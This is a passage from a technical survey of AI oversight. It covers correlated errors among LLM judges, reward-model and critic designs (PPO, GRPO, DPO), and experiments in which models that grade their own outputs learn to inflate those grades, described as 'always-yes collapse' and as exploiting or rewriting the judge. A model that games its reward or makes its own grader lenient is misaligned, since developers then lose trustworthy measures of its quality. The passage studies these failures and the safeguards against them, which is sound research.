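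All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. These questions can be ambiguous, and Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect a different reading of the task. For instance, the models marked sentences as contradictory too often. Kohli found about the same level of independence on a test that involved choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

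In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models on that second kind of task. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of answers. Their average error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The joint-miss formula gives nearly the same ratio for two judges that each err 8% of the time. The correlation is uncertain because each judge made only about 30 mistakes, but the researchers put it between 0.42 and 0.68. Errors by judges from different companies were about as correlated as errors by three versions of Google's Gemini.

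Small open-weight models, which anyone can download, made different mistakes from these frontier models, and the correlation between a small model's errors and a frontier model's averaged only 0.07. On average, the study's six frontier judges erred on about 11% of pairs and its five small judges on 34%. By the formula, two frontier judges would both be wrong on roughly 5.5% of pairs, but a frontier judge and a small one on only 4.8%, even though the small judge is much less accurate. The small judge would also object to a correct verdict on about 29% of pairs, compared with 5.5% for a second frontier judge. It would be useful for choosing cases that deserve a closer look, but it makes far too many errors to block requests alone.

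How the system combines overseers' verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote discards a correct minority view. A safety system can instead let any overseer stop an action or send it to a person, so that only one overseer has to notice a problem, though this also causes many more false alarms.

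#### Whether a different model family helps

The evidence that separation helps is strongest when the alternative is a model checking itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and verifiers on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured a verifier's benefit by how much more often the answers it accepted were correct than the solver's answers overall. Verifiers from a different model family than the solver helped most, those from the same family helped less, and models verifying their own answers helped least. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models were all more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, even in a fresh context that did not identify the author.

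This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Hossain and colleagues that frontier judges from different companies make errors almost as similar as those of judges from one company. But Lu and colleagues used openly available models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, whereas the high correlations come from much more capable models. Kim and colleagues also found that using a different company's model reduced agreement on errors by only a few percentage points. Choosing a model from another family is therefore better than letting a model check itself, but among the most capable models it may add much less independence than one would expect from models made by different companies.

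#### Why agreement can't prove independence

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that measuring how often overseers disagree can't reveal an error that all of them make. If every judge gave confident-sounding answers one point too many, the scores would be the same as if those answers really were one point better. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer or a reliable human label.

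Averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove such an error either, and a policy can learn to exploit it during training. Afrin and Shihab study a simple case in which a generator writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. As K grows, the winning answer is more likely to have scored well because of the judges' shared error. The upper limit on the expected loss of quality grows in proportion to √(log K), which rises slowly but never levels off.

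Even a measured correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key for some pairs so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong on them. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority verdicts had become less reliable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a related weakness in methods that search models' answers for contradictions. These methods cannot detect a false belief that two models hold consistently.

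Trusted test cases solve part of this problem, but the number needed grows quickly as the acceptable rate of joint misses falls. To be 95% confident that two overseers jointly miss fewer than 1% of harmful cases, a developer needs about 300 representative harmful cases with no joint miss. For a limit of 0.01%, it needs about 30,000. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. A developer can measure how often its overseers fail together on known kinds of harm, but can't show by testing that they will almost never do so.

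### Separation between institutions

Accounting and banking keep oversight separate mostly by assigning it to different people, and AI companies have begun to do this too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

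Outside assessors do well on the questions about training and evidence, because updates to the policy don't change them and access inside the company lets them look beyond what it chooses to publish. They could also supply the trusted cases needed to measure whether a policy and its overseers fail together. But they can't review each command before an agent runs it. Their work is oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense, and the company still needs a control that can act before the command runs.

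Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. These duties apply to the company, and none requires the overseer that runs alongside a model to be a separate system.

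Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or policing. Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for not clearly defining what that oversight must involve. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, leave them for the organisation using the system to put in place, or do both. The Act requires separate checkers only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In that case, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

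## Reward models and critics folded into the model being trained

Developers once needed four large networks to train a chatbot from human feedback, and now they often use two. Some of the networks they dropped were overseers, but others only helped calculate how far to change the policy, so removing them loses no oversight.

### The memory cost of four networks

In its full form, PPO keeps a policy, a critic, a reward model and a frozen reference copy of the original policy in memory. Suppose each has 70 billion weights. In a common setup, a weight that changes during training takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the correction training computes for it) and 12 for the optimiser, which stores a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages based on past gradients. A frozen weight takes only 2 bytes.

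The policy and the critic need 1,120 gigabytes each, and the reward model and the reference copy need 140 each, for a total of 2,520. Removing the critic reduces the total to 1,400, and if the policy also serves as the reward model, the total falls further to 1,260. These totals exclude activations and KV caches, and they vary with numerical precision.

The critic accounts for 44% of total memory and the reward model for less than 6%. Saving memory is therefore a good reason to remove the critic but a weak reason to merge the reward model into the policy, especially since the reward model can be smaller than the policy. A frozen reward model with 8 billion weights would need only 16 gigabytes.

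### How the critic disappeared

One way to save memory is to let the critic use the policy's trunk, meaning all of the network below its output layer. The value head is then a single added layer, typically with a few thousand weights, that turns the trunk's activations into a predicted reward. This removes almost all of the critic's 1,120 gigabytes. Training minimises a combined error,

policy error + c × (predicted reward − actual reward)²

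where c sets how much the prediction matters. Both terms change the trunk, so if c is too high, learning to predict rewards can interfere with learning to write.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the critic entirely. Within a group of answers to the same prompt, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

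where rᵢ is the answer's reward. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a setup with five answers to each of 128 prompts per batch. A program gives an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. If two of the five answers are right, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. If all five are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

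A short calculation shows why replacing the critic costs no oversight. For each answer y, the basic method changes the policy's weights in proportion to

(R(y) − b) × ∇log π(y)

where R(y) is the answer's reward, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make it more likely. The baseline b is the expected reward, which can come from a critic or a group average. On average over all the answers the policy might give, the baseline contributes

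b × Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = b × ∇Σ π(y) = b × ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. A bad baseline makes individual updates noisier, but on average they still move the policy towards whatever R rewards.

Practical systems don't follow this rule exactly. PPO often substitutes the critic's predictions for part of the reward, so a bad critic can temporarily push updates in the wrong direction. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers got the same score. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a version that subtracts the group average but skips the division. In all these methods, the critic or average only estimates the rewards that some other judge gives.

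GRPO saves memory but requires more text generation, because the policy must write several answers to every prompt. Every token in an answer also typically gets the same advantage, so if a proof has nine good steps and a fatal error in the tenth, all ten lose credit. An accurate critic could have identified the step where the proof went wrong.

### Where direct preference optimisation puts the reward model

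Researchers at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It learns from the same human choices between answers, but uses neither a critic nor a separate reward model. Its starting point is the usual goal of training on human feedback, which is to earn high rewards without drifting too far from the reference copy. For a single prompt, the best policy π is the one that maximises

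Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β·log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))]

where the sum covers all possible answers, r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference copy gives that answer, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The solution is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the reference copy's probabilities and raises them for answers with high rewards. Solving this equation for the reward gives

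r(y) = β·log(π\*(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

Substituting this expression for r(y) back into the goal confirms the solution. The goal becomes β·log Z minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π\*, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best choice of π is π\*.

The equation for r(y) also works in reverse. If a policy gives some probability to every answer the reference copy could give, it is the best policy for the reward β·log(π ÷ π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO treats this as the policy's implicit reward.

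The remaining step is to connect the implicit reward with human choices. As *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains, developers normally train a reward model on human preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

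Z is almost impossible to calculate, because it covers every possible answer. But β·log Z is the same for both answers, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β·log(π(A) ÷ π_ref(A)) − β·log(π(B) ÷ π_ref(B)))

DPO adjusts the policy's weights to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible under this formula. Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy has become eight times as likely as the reference copy to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × log 8, or about 0.21, and 0.1 × log 0.5, or about −0.07. The formula gives the human choice a probability of 57%, up from 50% before training, and further training would widen the gap between the two rewards.

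Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) builds the reward model into the policy. Anyone who has the policy and the reference copy can compute an implicit reward for any answer and test it against human choices that were not in the training data. For a model with 70 billion weights, DPO needs about 1,260 gigabytes of memory, or 1,120 if developers calculate the reference copy's probabilities in advance.

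DPO keeps the human choices, the original outside evidence that a separate reward model only learns to approximate. But developers lose a frozen scorer that can grade answers the policy writes later in training. In DPO's basic form, the policy learns from a fixed collection of pairs, so nobody checks the new kinds of answer it starts to give. Developers can restore that check by having people or a separate judge choose between fresh answers, but then they need an overseer again.

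### Policies that grade their own answers

In 2024, researchers at Meta and New York University built self-rewarding language models. The model wrote several answers to a prompt and graded each one out of five against written criteria. The researchers took the best and worst answers as a preference pair and used DPO to train the model on many such pairs. The improved model then wrote and graded the answers for the next round. The researchers wanted the judge to improve along with the policy, which isn't possible with a frozen reward model. People supplied the initial examples of good answers and good grading, but later training relied on the model's own grades.

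The table compares these methods for a policy with 70 billion weights, assuming that any separate critic or reward model is the same size and that GRPO keeps a reference copy.

| Method | Memory | What judges the answers | Does training the policy change the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a separate critic | 2,520 GB | Frozen reward model | No |
| PPO with a value head | 1,400 GB | Frozen reward model | No |
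| GRPO with a reward model | 1,400 GB | Frozen reward model | No |
| GRPO with a program that checks answers | 1,260 GB | The program | No |
| DPO on recorded human choices | 1,260 GB | People, before training | No, but the implicit reward changes |
| GRPO with the policy as judge | 1,260 GB | The policy | Yes |

Checking answers with a program takes the same memory as having the policy judge itself, but only the program is independent of the policy. So the number of networks in a training run is a poor measure of how much oversight remains.

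### What DeepSeek and Moonshot report

DeepSeek's current models are the clearest example of a developer merging the judge into the policy. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a "generative reward model" (GRM), which writes out an assessment of an answer instead of only producing a number. DeepSeek uses it in place of conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. The "actor network", which is the policy, "natively functions as the GRM", and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and to answer at the same time.

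DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases where they work. Elsewhere, the policy judges its own outputs against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. This self-judging happens in specialist models, each trained for one domain, such as coding or following instructions. More than ten of these specialists then serve as teachers for the final model, which writes its own text and learns to match the teachers' probabilities for each next token. No judge gives rewards at that stage, but the final model can still pick up bad habits that a specialist learned by grading itself too generously.

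Moonshot used a similar method for Kimi K2 in 2025. Its Kimi announcement describes a "self-judging mechanism where the model acts as its own critic" on tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing a research report. "Critic" here means a judge that sets rewards, unlike the critic in PPO. K2 compares pairs of its own answers against rubrics and ranks them. Some rubrics describe general values such as clarity, and others block known tricks for getting a high score, such as opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why the answer is good.

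Moonshot also keeps retraining the judge during reinforcement learning, using results from tasks that a program can check. These results give the judge outside evidence, but only from tasks with clear answers. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks, where errors in the judge's preferences would be much harder to notice. K2's rubrics penalise disclaimers and hedging, and Moonshot acknowledges that they may favour confident answers even when a question is uncertain.

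For its next model, Moonshot extended generative reward models to coding agents, search agents and other uses. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't specify whether these reward models share the policy's weights, but it describes one separate judge, the older K2, which checks answers to artificial visual puzzles. Moonshot built K2.5 from a K2 checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights), so this judge is closely related to the policy, but training K2.5 doesn't change the judge.

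#### A separate verifier that teaches self-grading

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious route to a model that judges itself. The goal was a model that could write mathematical proofs and find the errors in them. When asked to produce a proof and assess it in one go, the proof writer tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

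They therefore trained the verifier first. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if slightly flawed and 0 if fundamentally wrong, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. But the verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors it listed. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second overseer, a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the errors are real and justify the score. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

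The proof writer starts from the verifier's weights and then trains separately. It writes a proof and a self-assessment, and the verifier grades both. If the output follows the required format, the reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score × quality of self-assessment)

Accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the writer's score for its own proof and the verifier's score. A writer that produces a worthless proof and gives it full marks receives a reward of 0. If it instead scores the proof as worthless and correctly explains why, it receives 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so solving the problem raises the reward much more than honest self-assessment does.

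In each round, the researchers trained the verifier before the writer, so the writer couldn't raise its reward by changing the verifier's weights. Between rounds, they merged both skills into one checkpoint and used it to start the next verifier. In the last two rounds, an automated process in which the models made repeated checks replaced human labelling entirely, though its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

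The final model writes and checks proofs without a separate verifier. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 candidate proofs, checks each one 64 times and rewrites the best. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. These results show that a model can become a useful judge of its own work, but Shao and colleagues used a separate verifier throughout training, so it's unclear whether the model could have learned this without one.

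### The reasons for merging the judge

#### Memory and simpler pipelines

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, explicitly gives saving computing resources as a reason for merging the reward model into the model being trained. The method turns each prompt into a checklist and sets the reward to the share of items that an answer satisfies. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3. In one version, the model being trained checks the items itself, which removes the need to run a separate reward model during training and can reduce the computing resources needed for generation.

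DeepSeek's report doesn't give memory as a reason for making the policy its own judge. DeepSeek's engineers already keep the weights of more than ten large teacher models in central storage and load them when needed. A judge that writes its assessments would be harder to manage this way because it has to generate text, while a teacher only processes finished text, but developers could still collect answers and grade them in batches.

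The same report does cite simplicity as a reason for a different merge. Chatbots often use a small extra model for tasks such as deciding whether a question needs a web search. DeepSeek moved these tasks into the main model, which can reuse its KV cache. This avoided "the engineering overhead of maintaining and iterating an extra small model". A training team could make the same argument against a separate judge, which needs its own servers, updates and tests.

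#### Policies that outgrow a fixed judge

Another reason for merging is reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit the mistakes of a frozen reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. Researchers trained a policy with 4 billion weights against a separate judge of the same size, which they had trained to reason before giving a verdict. They measured the policy's quality with a "Gold" Elo rating, where a higher number means winning more comparisons. The rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. A policy trained for equally long against an off-the-shelf judge reached 542.

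The same study suggests that decline is not inevitable. Among judges that gave verdicts without reasoning, the trained judge produced a better policy than the off-the-shelf one throughout the run. The peak ratings were 961 and 476, respectively.

Merging lets the judge change along with the policy, but developers can also update a separate judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a separate language model that learns to judge answers sampled from the current policy and then supplies the rewards for training that policy. Training the judge on the policy's own answers improved the results.

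A verifier that shares the policy's weights also creates a new way to earn a high reward. Dash and colleagues explain that with a fixed verifier, the policy can gain only by writing answers that the verifier already scores highly. With shared weights, training can also make the verifier more lenient, and the researchers had to add safeguards to stop it from approving almost everything. Their checklists stay fixed throughout training, so the policy can't rewrite the requirements.

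#### Better judging

DeepSeek mainly argues that the policy is a better judge. Its report claims that combining the two roles brings the model's reasoning into its assessments, "resulting in highly robust scoring", and that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The description of the method does not measure it against an equally capable separate judge, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from merging.

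The argument is most persuasive for the strongest models, because their developers have no much larger model to use as a judge. Dash and colleagues point out that self-judging works even when no stronger outside judge is available. Developers of small models rarely face that problem. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, used PPO to train a policy with 1.7 billion weights, with rewards from a separate NVIDIA judge about nineteen times larger, at 32 billion. At 2 bytes per weight, the frozen judge needs about 64 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the policy needs while it trains.

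But even a frontier developer can use a frozen copy of the policy as the judge. A copy saved at the start of a training round would judge about as well as the policy did at that point, and training couldn't make it more lenient during the round. For a model with 70 billion weights, the copy would add 140 gigabytes to the 1,260. A team that already keeps a reference copy could use that instead, and might need little extra memory beyond the judge's KV cache. The judge would still tend to make the same mistakes as the policy, because it is an earlier version of the same model.

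### Separate judges in current training

Many recent projects still use a separate judge. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two low-compute versions on a policy with 4 billion weights. In one, a model with 8 billion weights writes a yes-or-no verdict on every item in a rubric. In the other, a probe reads a frozen judge's activations, which saves the compute needed to write out verdicts. Training changes only the policy in both cases.

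*Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes TaoLive's digital avatar agent, whose developers used separate models for the policy, the training rewards and the final evaluation. The policy is a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplies the rewards. A majority vote of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max decides the final evaluation scores. The developers compared this panel with human labels before relying on it.

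The developers emphasise that the training judge isn't on the final panel, so the policy can't score well there just by exploiting one model's quirks. But V4-Flash and V4-Pro come from the same family, and Qwen3.7-Max is related to the policy. V4-Pro also wrote examples for the policy's earlier training. The developers note that V4-Pro can't decide a result alone because a majority takes two votes. If V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max made the same mistake, though, their two votes would still decide the result, so the comparison with human labels is an important check on the panel.

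## What happens when a model's judge shares its weights

When a policy judges its own answers during training, every update to the policy also changes the judge. Two experiments from 2026 measured the effects. Dash and colleagues trained a language model to follow instructions, and Chen and Pan, in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained models that create images. In both experiments, a model without safeguards gave itself higher and higher rewards while its work got worse by independent measures.

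### Two ways to earn a higher reward

If a judge simply accepts or rejects each answer, the policy's average reward is

g × a + (1 − g) × w

where g is the share of answers that are good, a is the share of good answers the judge accepts, and w is the share of bad answers it wrongly accepts. The table gives an invented example in which the reward rises while quality falls.

| | Good answers (g) | Good answers accepted (a) | Bad answers accepted (w) | Average reward |
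|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 30% | 0.66 |
| After training with a frozen judge | 50% | 90% | 60% | 0.75 |
| After training with a shared judge | 50% | 95% | 85% | 0.90 |

Chen and Pan distinguish "exploiting", where the policy learns to write bad answers that the judge tends to accept, from "rewriting", where training changes a shared judge's standards. Exploiting can happen even with a frozen judge. In the example, quality falls by ten percentage points either way, but a developer who watched only the reward would think the shared judge had produced the better model.

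Training can change the judge even when it doesn't target the judge. The basic update treats each answer's reward as a fixed number and doesn't directly adjust the judge to raise it. But the update changes weights that the judge shares, so the judge may later score the same answer differently. Chen and Pan blocked any direct route from the reward to the judge's weights, but their shared judge still changed.

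Dash and colleagues argue that this side effect is more likely to make a judge lenient than strict, because a more lenient judge raises the measured reward just as better answers do, and ordinary training does not favour better answers over a more lenient judge. At the extreme, the judge accepts every answer and the policy can no longer learn from its judgements.

### A language model that learned to say yes

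Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on prompts that each had several requirements, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. DeepSeek-R1, a separate model, turned each prompt into a checklist in advance, usually with five to eight yes-or-no questions. The researchers measured progress on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. They did not use that program's results to train Command R7B.

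In the simplest version, the policy answered the checklist questions about its own work and trained on the results. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, while the reward it gave itself went up. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". They also point to correlated errors, where the answers a policy most easily produces may be the ones its own judge is most likely to overrate.

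#### Three safeguards

Their repaired method, Soft-SVeRL, has the training objective

J = J_gen + λ_v × J_ver − λ_p × J_part

J_gen is the checklist reward for the policy's answers, J_ver rewards correct judgments on labelled examples, and J_part measures how often the judge outputs yes in a selected set of doubtful cases. λ_v and λ_p control how much J_ver and J_part count.

The model judges each checklist item several times, and the item counts as met only if at least 75% of the votes are yes, which makes the reward less noisy.

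Another method trains the model as a judge. Some of its training examples have known labels, which provide a standard independent of the model's own judgments. Others come from the policy's latest answers, with labels based on the model's own votes. When there are eight votes, six or more yes votes make a positive example, three or fewer make a negative one, and the method leaves out items with four or five.

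The last safeguard is the penalty, J_part. When an answer fails at least one item, the penalty lowers the judge's yes rate on every item in that answer that received any yes votes. This discourages lenient votes, but it can also discourage correct ones. If an answer has the required three bullet points but uses a forbidden word, the penalty discourages a yes on the bullet points too. This may explain why reducing the penalty weight λ_p from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the IFEval score from 74.8% to 75.6%.

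Adding the policy's latest answers to the judge's training examples raised the score to 76.3%, and increasing the votes per item from three to eight raised it to 77.0%. The extra votes use up some of the computation that merging was meant to save. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, so a six-item checklist requires 48 judgments with one vote per item and 384 with eight.

#### How much of the gap comes from sharing

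The table compares these results with runs that used other judges. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are open-weight models from OpenAI.

| Judge | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The policy, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy, with all three safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| The initial policy, unchanged | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
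| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| The rule-checking program | 500 | 88.9% |

The difference between 77.0% and 85.0% doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because the external judges were also stronger models and their runs were up to five times as long. Judge strength clearly matters, since using the unchanged initial policy as the judge produced no improvement, even though it shared no updates with the model it judged.

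The run with that frozen copy is the best comparison for the shared run without safeguards, because both began with the same model as judge. The frozen-judge run ended where it started, but the shared run ended almost 19 points lower. Sharing weights probably caused most of that difference, although the shared run was twice as long.

The protected run beat the frozen copy by about three points in half as many steps, but it also had labelled examples and eight votes per item, while the frozen copy voted once. A fair test would give a separate copy of the model the same labels, votes and training time. The protected runs also lasted only 100 steps, so it's unclear whether the safeguards would prevent a collapse that took 400 steps to develop without them.

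The checklists also made a large difference. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, the score at step 200 fell from 82.4% to 75.1% when the initial policy wrote the checklists instead of DeepSeek-R1. A developer who lets the policy write the standard as well as apply it could therefore lose much of the benefit of a separate judge.

### Separating exploiting from rewriting

Chen and Pan studied image generators that can also answer questions about images. These models first produce a latent, a compact numerical version of an image, which a decoder turns into pixels. Because the same model can read latents, it can judge its work without decoding the image into pixels or calling another network. A training step took about 2.5 seconds with self-judging and 10.4 seconds when a separate model judged every finished image.

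The main model, Scale-RAE, has about 3.9 billion weights. The reward was how strongly it preferred "Yes" when asked whether a latent matched the prompt.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. The judge used either the weights that training was changing or the original frozen weights. Its score measured either how well the image matched the prompt or how accurately the model could remove noise added to the latent. The noise score was a control to check whether any self-awarded reward would do the same damage.

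The researchers trained the same adapters for 2,000 steps in all four versions and ran each version five times. The shared and frozen versions differed only in which weights the judge used. For outside evidence, they used a panel of three independent image-scoring models and two public benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, which test whether images match their prompts.

Scale-RAE began with a GenEval score of 49.5 out of 100. It lost 7.6 points after training on prompt-matching scores from the frozen judge and 9.4 points after training on those from the shared judge. On DPG-Bench, it lost 3.0 points with the frozen judge and 3.9 with the shared one. The noise score barely changed GenEval results with either judge, so rewards a model gives itself don't always cause this damage.

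Most of the benchmark loss therefore occurred even with a frozen judge, and sharing added 1.8 points on GenEval. Sharing had a clearer effect on the gap between the model's scores for its own work and the panel's scores. Chen and Pan measured the change in each score in standard deviations and subtracted the panel's change from the model's. The gap was 1.9 to 3.0 in the five frozen runs and 4.9 to 6.5 in the five shared runs. If sharing made no difference, the chance of all five shared runs having larger gaps than all five frozen runs would be 1 in 252.

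To test the judge directly, the researchers prepared 300 prompts before training, each with a latent that matched the prompt and one that didn't. They measured the judge's AUC, which here is the probability that it scores the matching latent higher (0.5 if it guesses). The frozen judge's AUC remained at 0.812, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630, which means the shared judge lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This loss matters particularly if the developer also plans to use the model to check its own work after deployment.

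The failures would be easy to miss in a quick look through the images, which remained varied and well formed. But a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. Three people compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. When they expressed a preference, they said the original model's image matched the prompt better in 68% of comparisons with the frozen-judge model and 74% of those with the shared-judge model. They had no clear preference about visual quality.

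### Why a frozen judge goes stale

A frozen judge becomes less reliable as the policy's output changes. Chen and Pan found that the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and the outside panel's scores on the policy's latest images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training.

The prepared test did not detect this. The judge still scored 0.812 on the original latents because neither the latents nor the judge's weights had changed. A developer can therefore use a fixed set of labelled answers to detect rewriting, but needs fresh labels on the policy's current answers to detect exploiting.

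This weakens the case for freezing a copy of the policy at the start of each training round, because the policy can learn the copy's blind spots. Chen and Pan also tried updating the judge between rounds. In five rounds of 2,000 steps each, they trained the judge on the policy's latest images, using labels from the judge itself, and froze it again. Each update restored some agreement with the panel, but peak agreement fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

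The judge supplied its own labels, so this doesn't mean every kind of refresh fails. Shao and colleagues, for example, retrained their proof verifier between rounds, at first using labels from mathematicians. New outside labels can correct mistakes that a judge's own labels tend to repeat.

### A locked judge with a few outside scores

To stop rewriting, Chen and Pan let the judge change with the policy for 250 steps, then freeze a copy and use it for the rest of training. They also send a small share of images to the outside panel and use its scores as the rewards for those images, which limits exploiting.

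The locked copy takes little extra space because training changes only the adapters. The system saves one extra set of adapter weights and reuses the rest of the model. A developer who trains all of a model's weights would need a full second copy.

Locking the judge and adding outside scores each roughly halved the fall in the panel's average score, and together they nearly eliminated it. With a shared judge and no outside scoring, the average fell by 1.19 on the panel's standardised scale. Locking the judge alone reduced the fall to 0.54, and adding outside scores for 1 image in 16 alone reduced it to 0.59. Doing both reduced it to 0.03.

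The researchers also tested a common alternative, a penalty for drifting from the original model. They tried seven settings, including no penalty, with five runs each. None of the 35 runs matched the basic repair's gain in self-awarded reward without a noticeable drop in the panel's score. The original model could plausibly have made the exploitative images, so a penalty strong enough to prevent them also prevented useful learning. All these runs used the shared judge, so they don't show whether a penalty would work better with a locked one.

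#### Choosing which images to check

The full method scores each image with both the still-changing judge and the locked copy to determine when to consult the panel. A large positive gap means that training has raised the judge's score for that image. When the gaps in a group of 12 images are unusually large, the system sends the three images with the highest gaps to the panel and uses the panel's scores to adjust the rewards for the others. Doing this on a quarter of training steps means the panel checks an average of 1 image in 16 (1/4 × 3/12).

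The full method also scores each latent several times with different amounts of added noise, so an image has to match its prompt at more than one noise level. The table gives the results for Scale-RAE.

| How training supplied rewards | Share of images with outside scores | GenEval score | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 49.5 | Not applicable |
| Locked judge only | None | 44.9 | 2.5 |
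| Locked judge plus panel | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 2.6 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 2.9 |
| Panel only | All | 51.5 | 7.4 |
| Separate image-and-text model only | All | 56.0 | 10.4 |

Scoring every image with the panel raised the panel's own score far more than the other methods did, but it gave a worse GenEval result than using the panel to score 1 image in 16. A policy can exploit an outside judge too, so more outside scoring is not always better.

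The full method also differs from the separate judge in more than merging. It scores latents at several noise levels, while the separate judge scores only finished images. The model trained with a simple locked judge and occasional panel scores did slightly worse than the one trained with the separate judge, but each step took about a quarter of the time.

Chen and Pan repeated the main tests on Show-o2, a generator with a different design. Training with the locked judge alone reduced its GenEval score from 73.0 to 69.4, and the full method raised it to 79.2. They ran the complete two-by-two comparison only on Scale-RAE, so the evidence separating exploiting from rewriting comes from one model.

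### Evidence from language models

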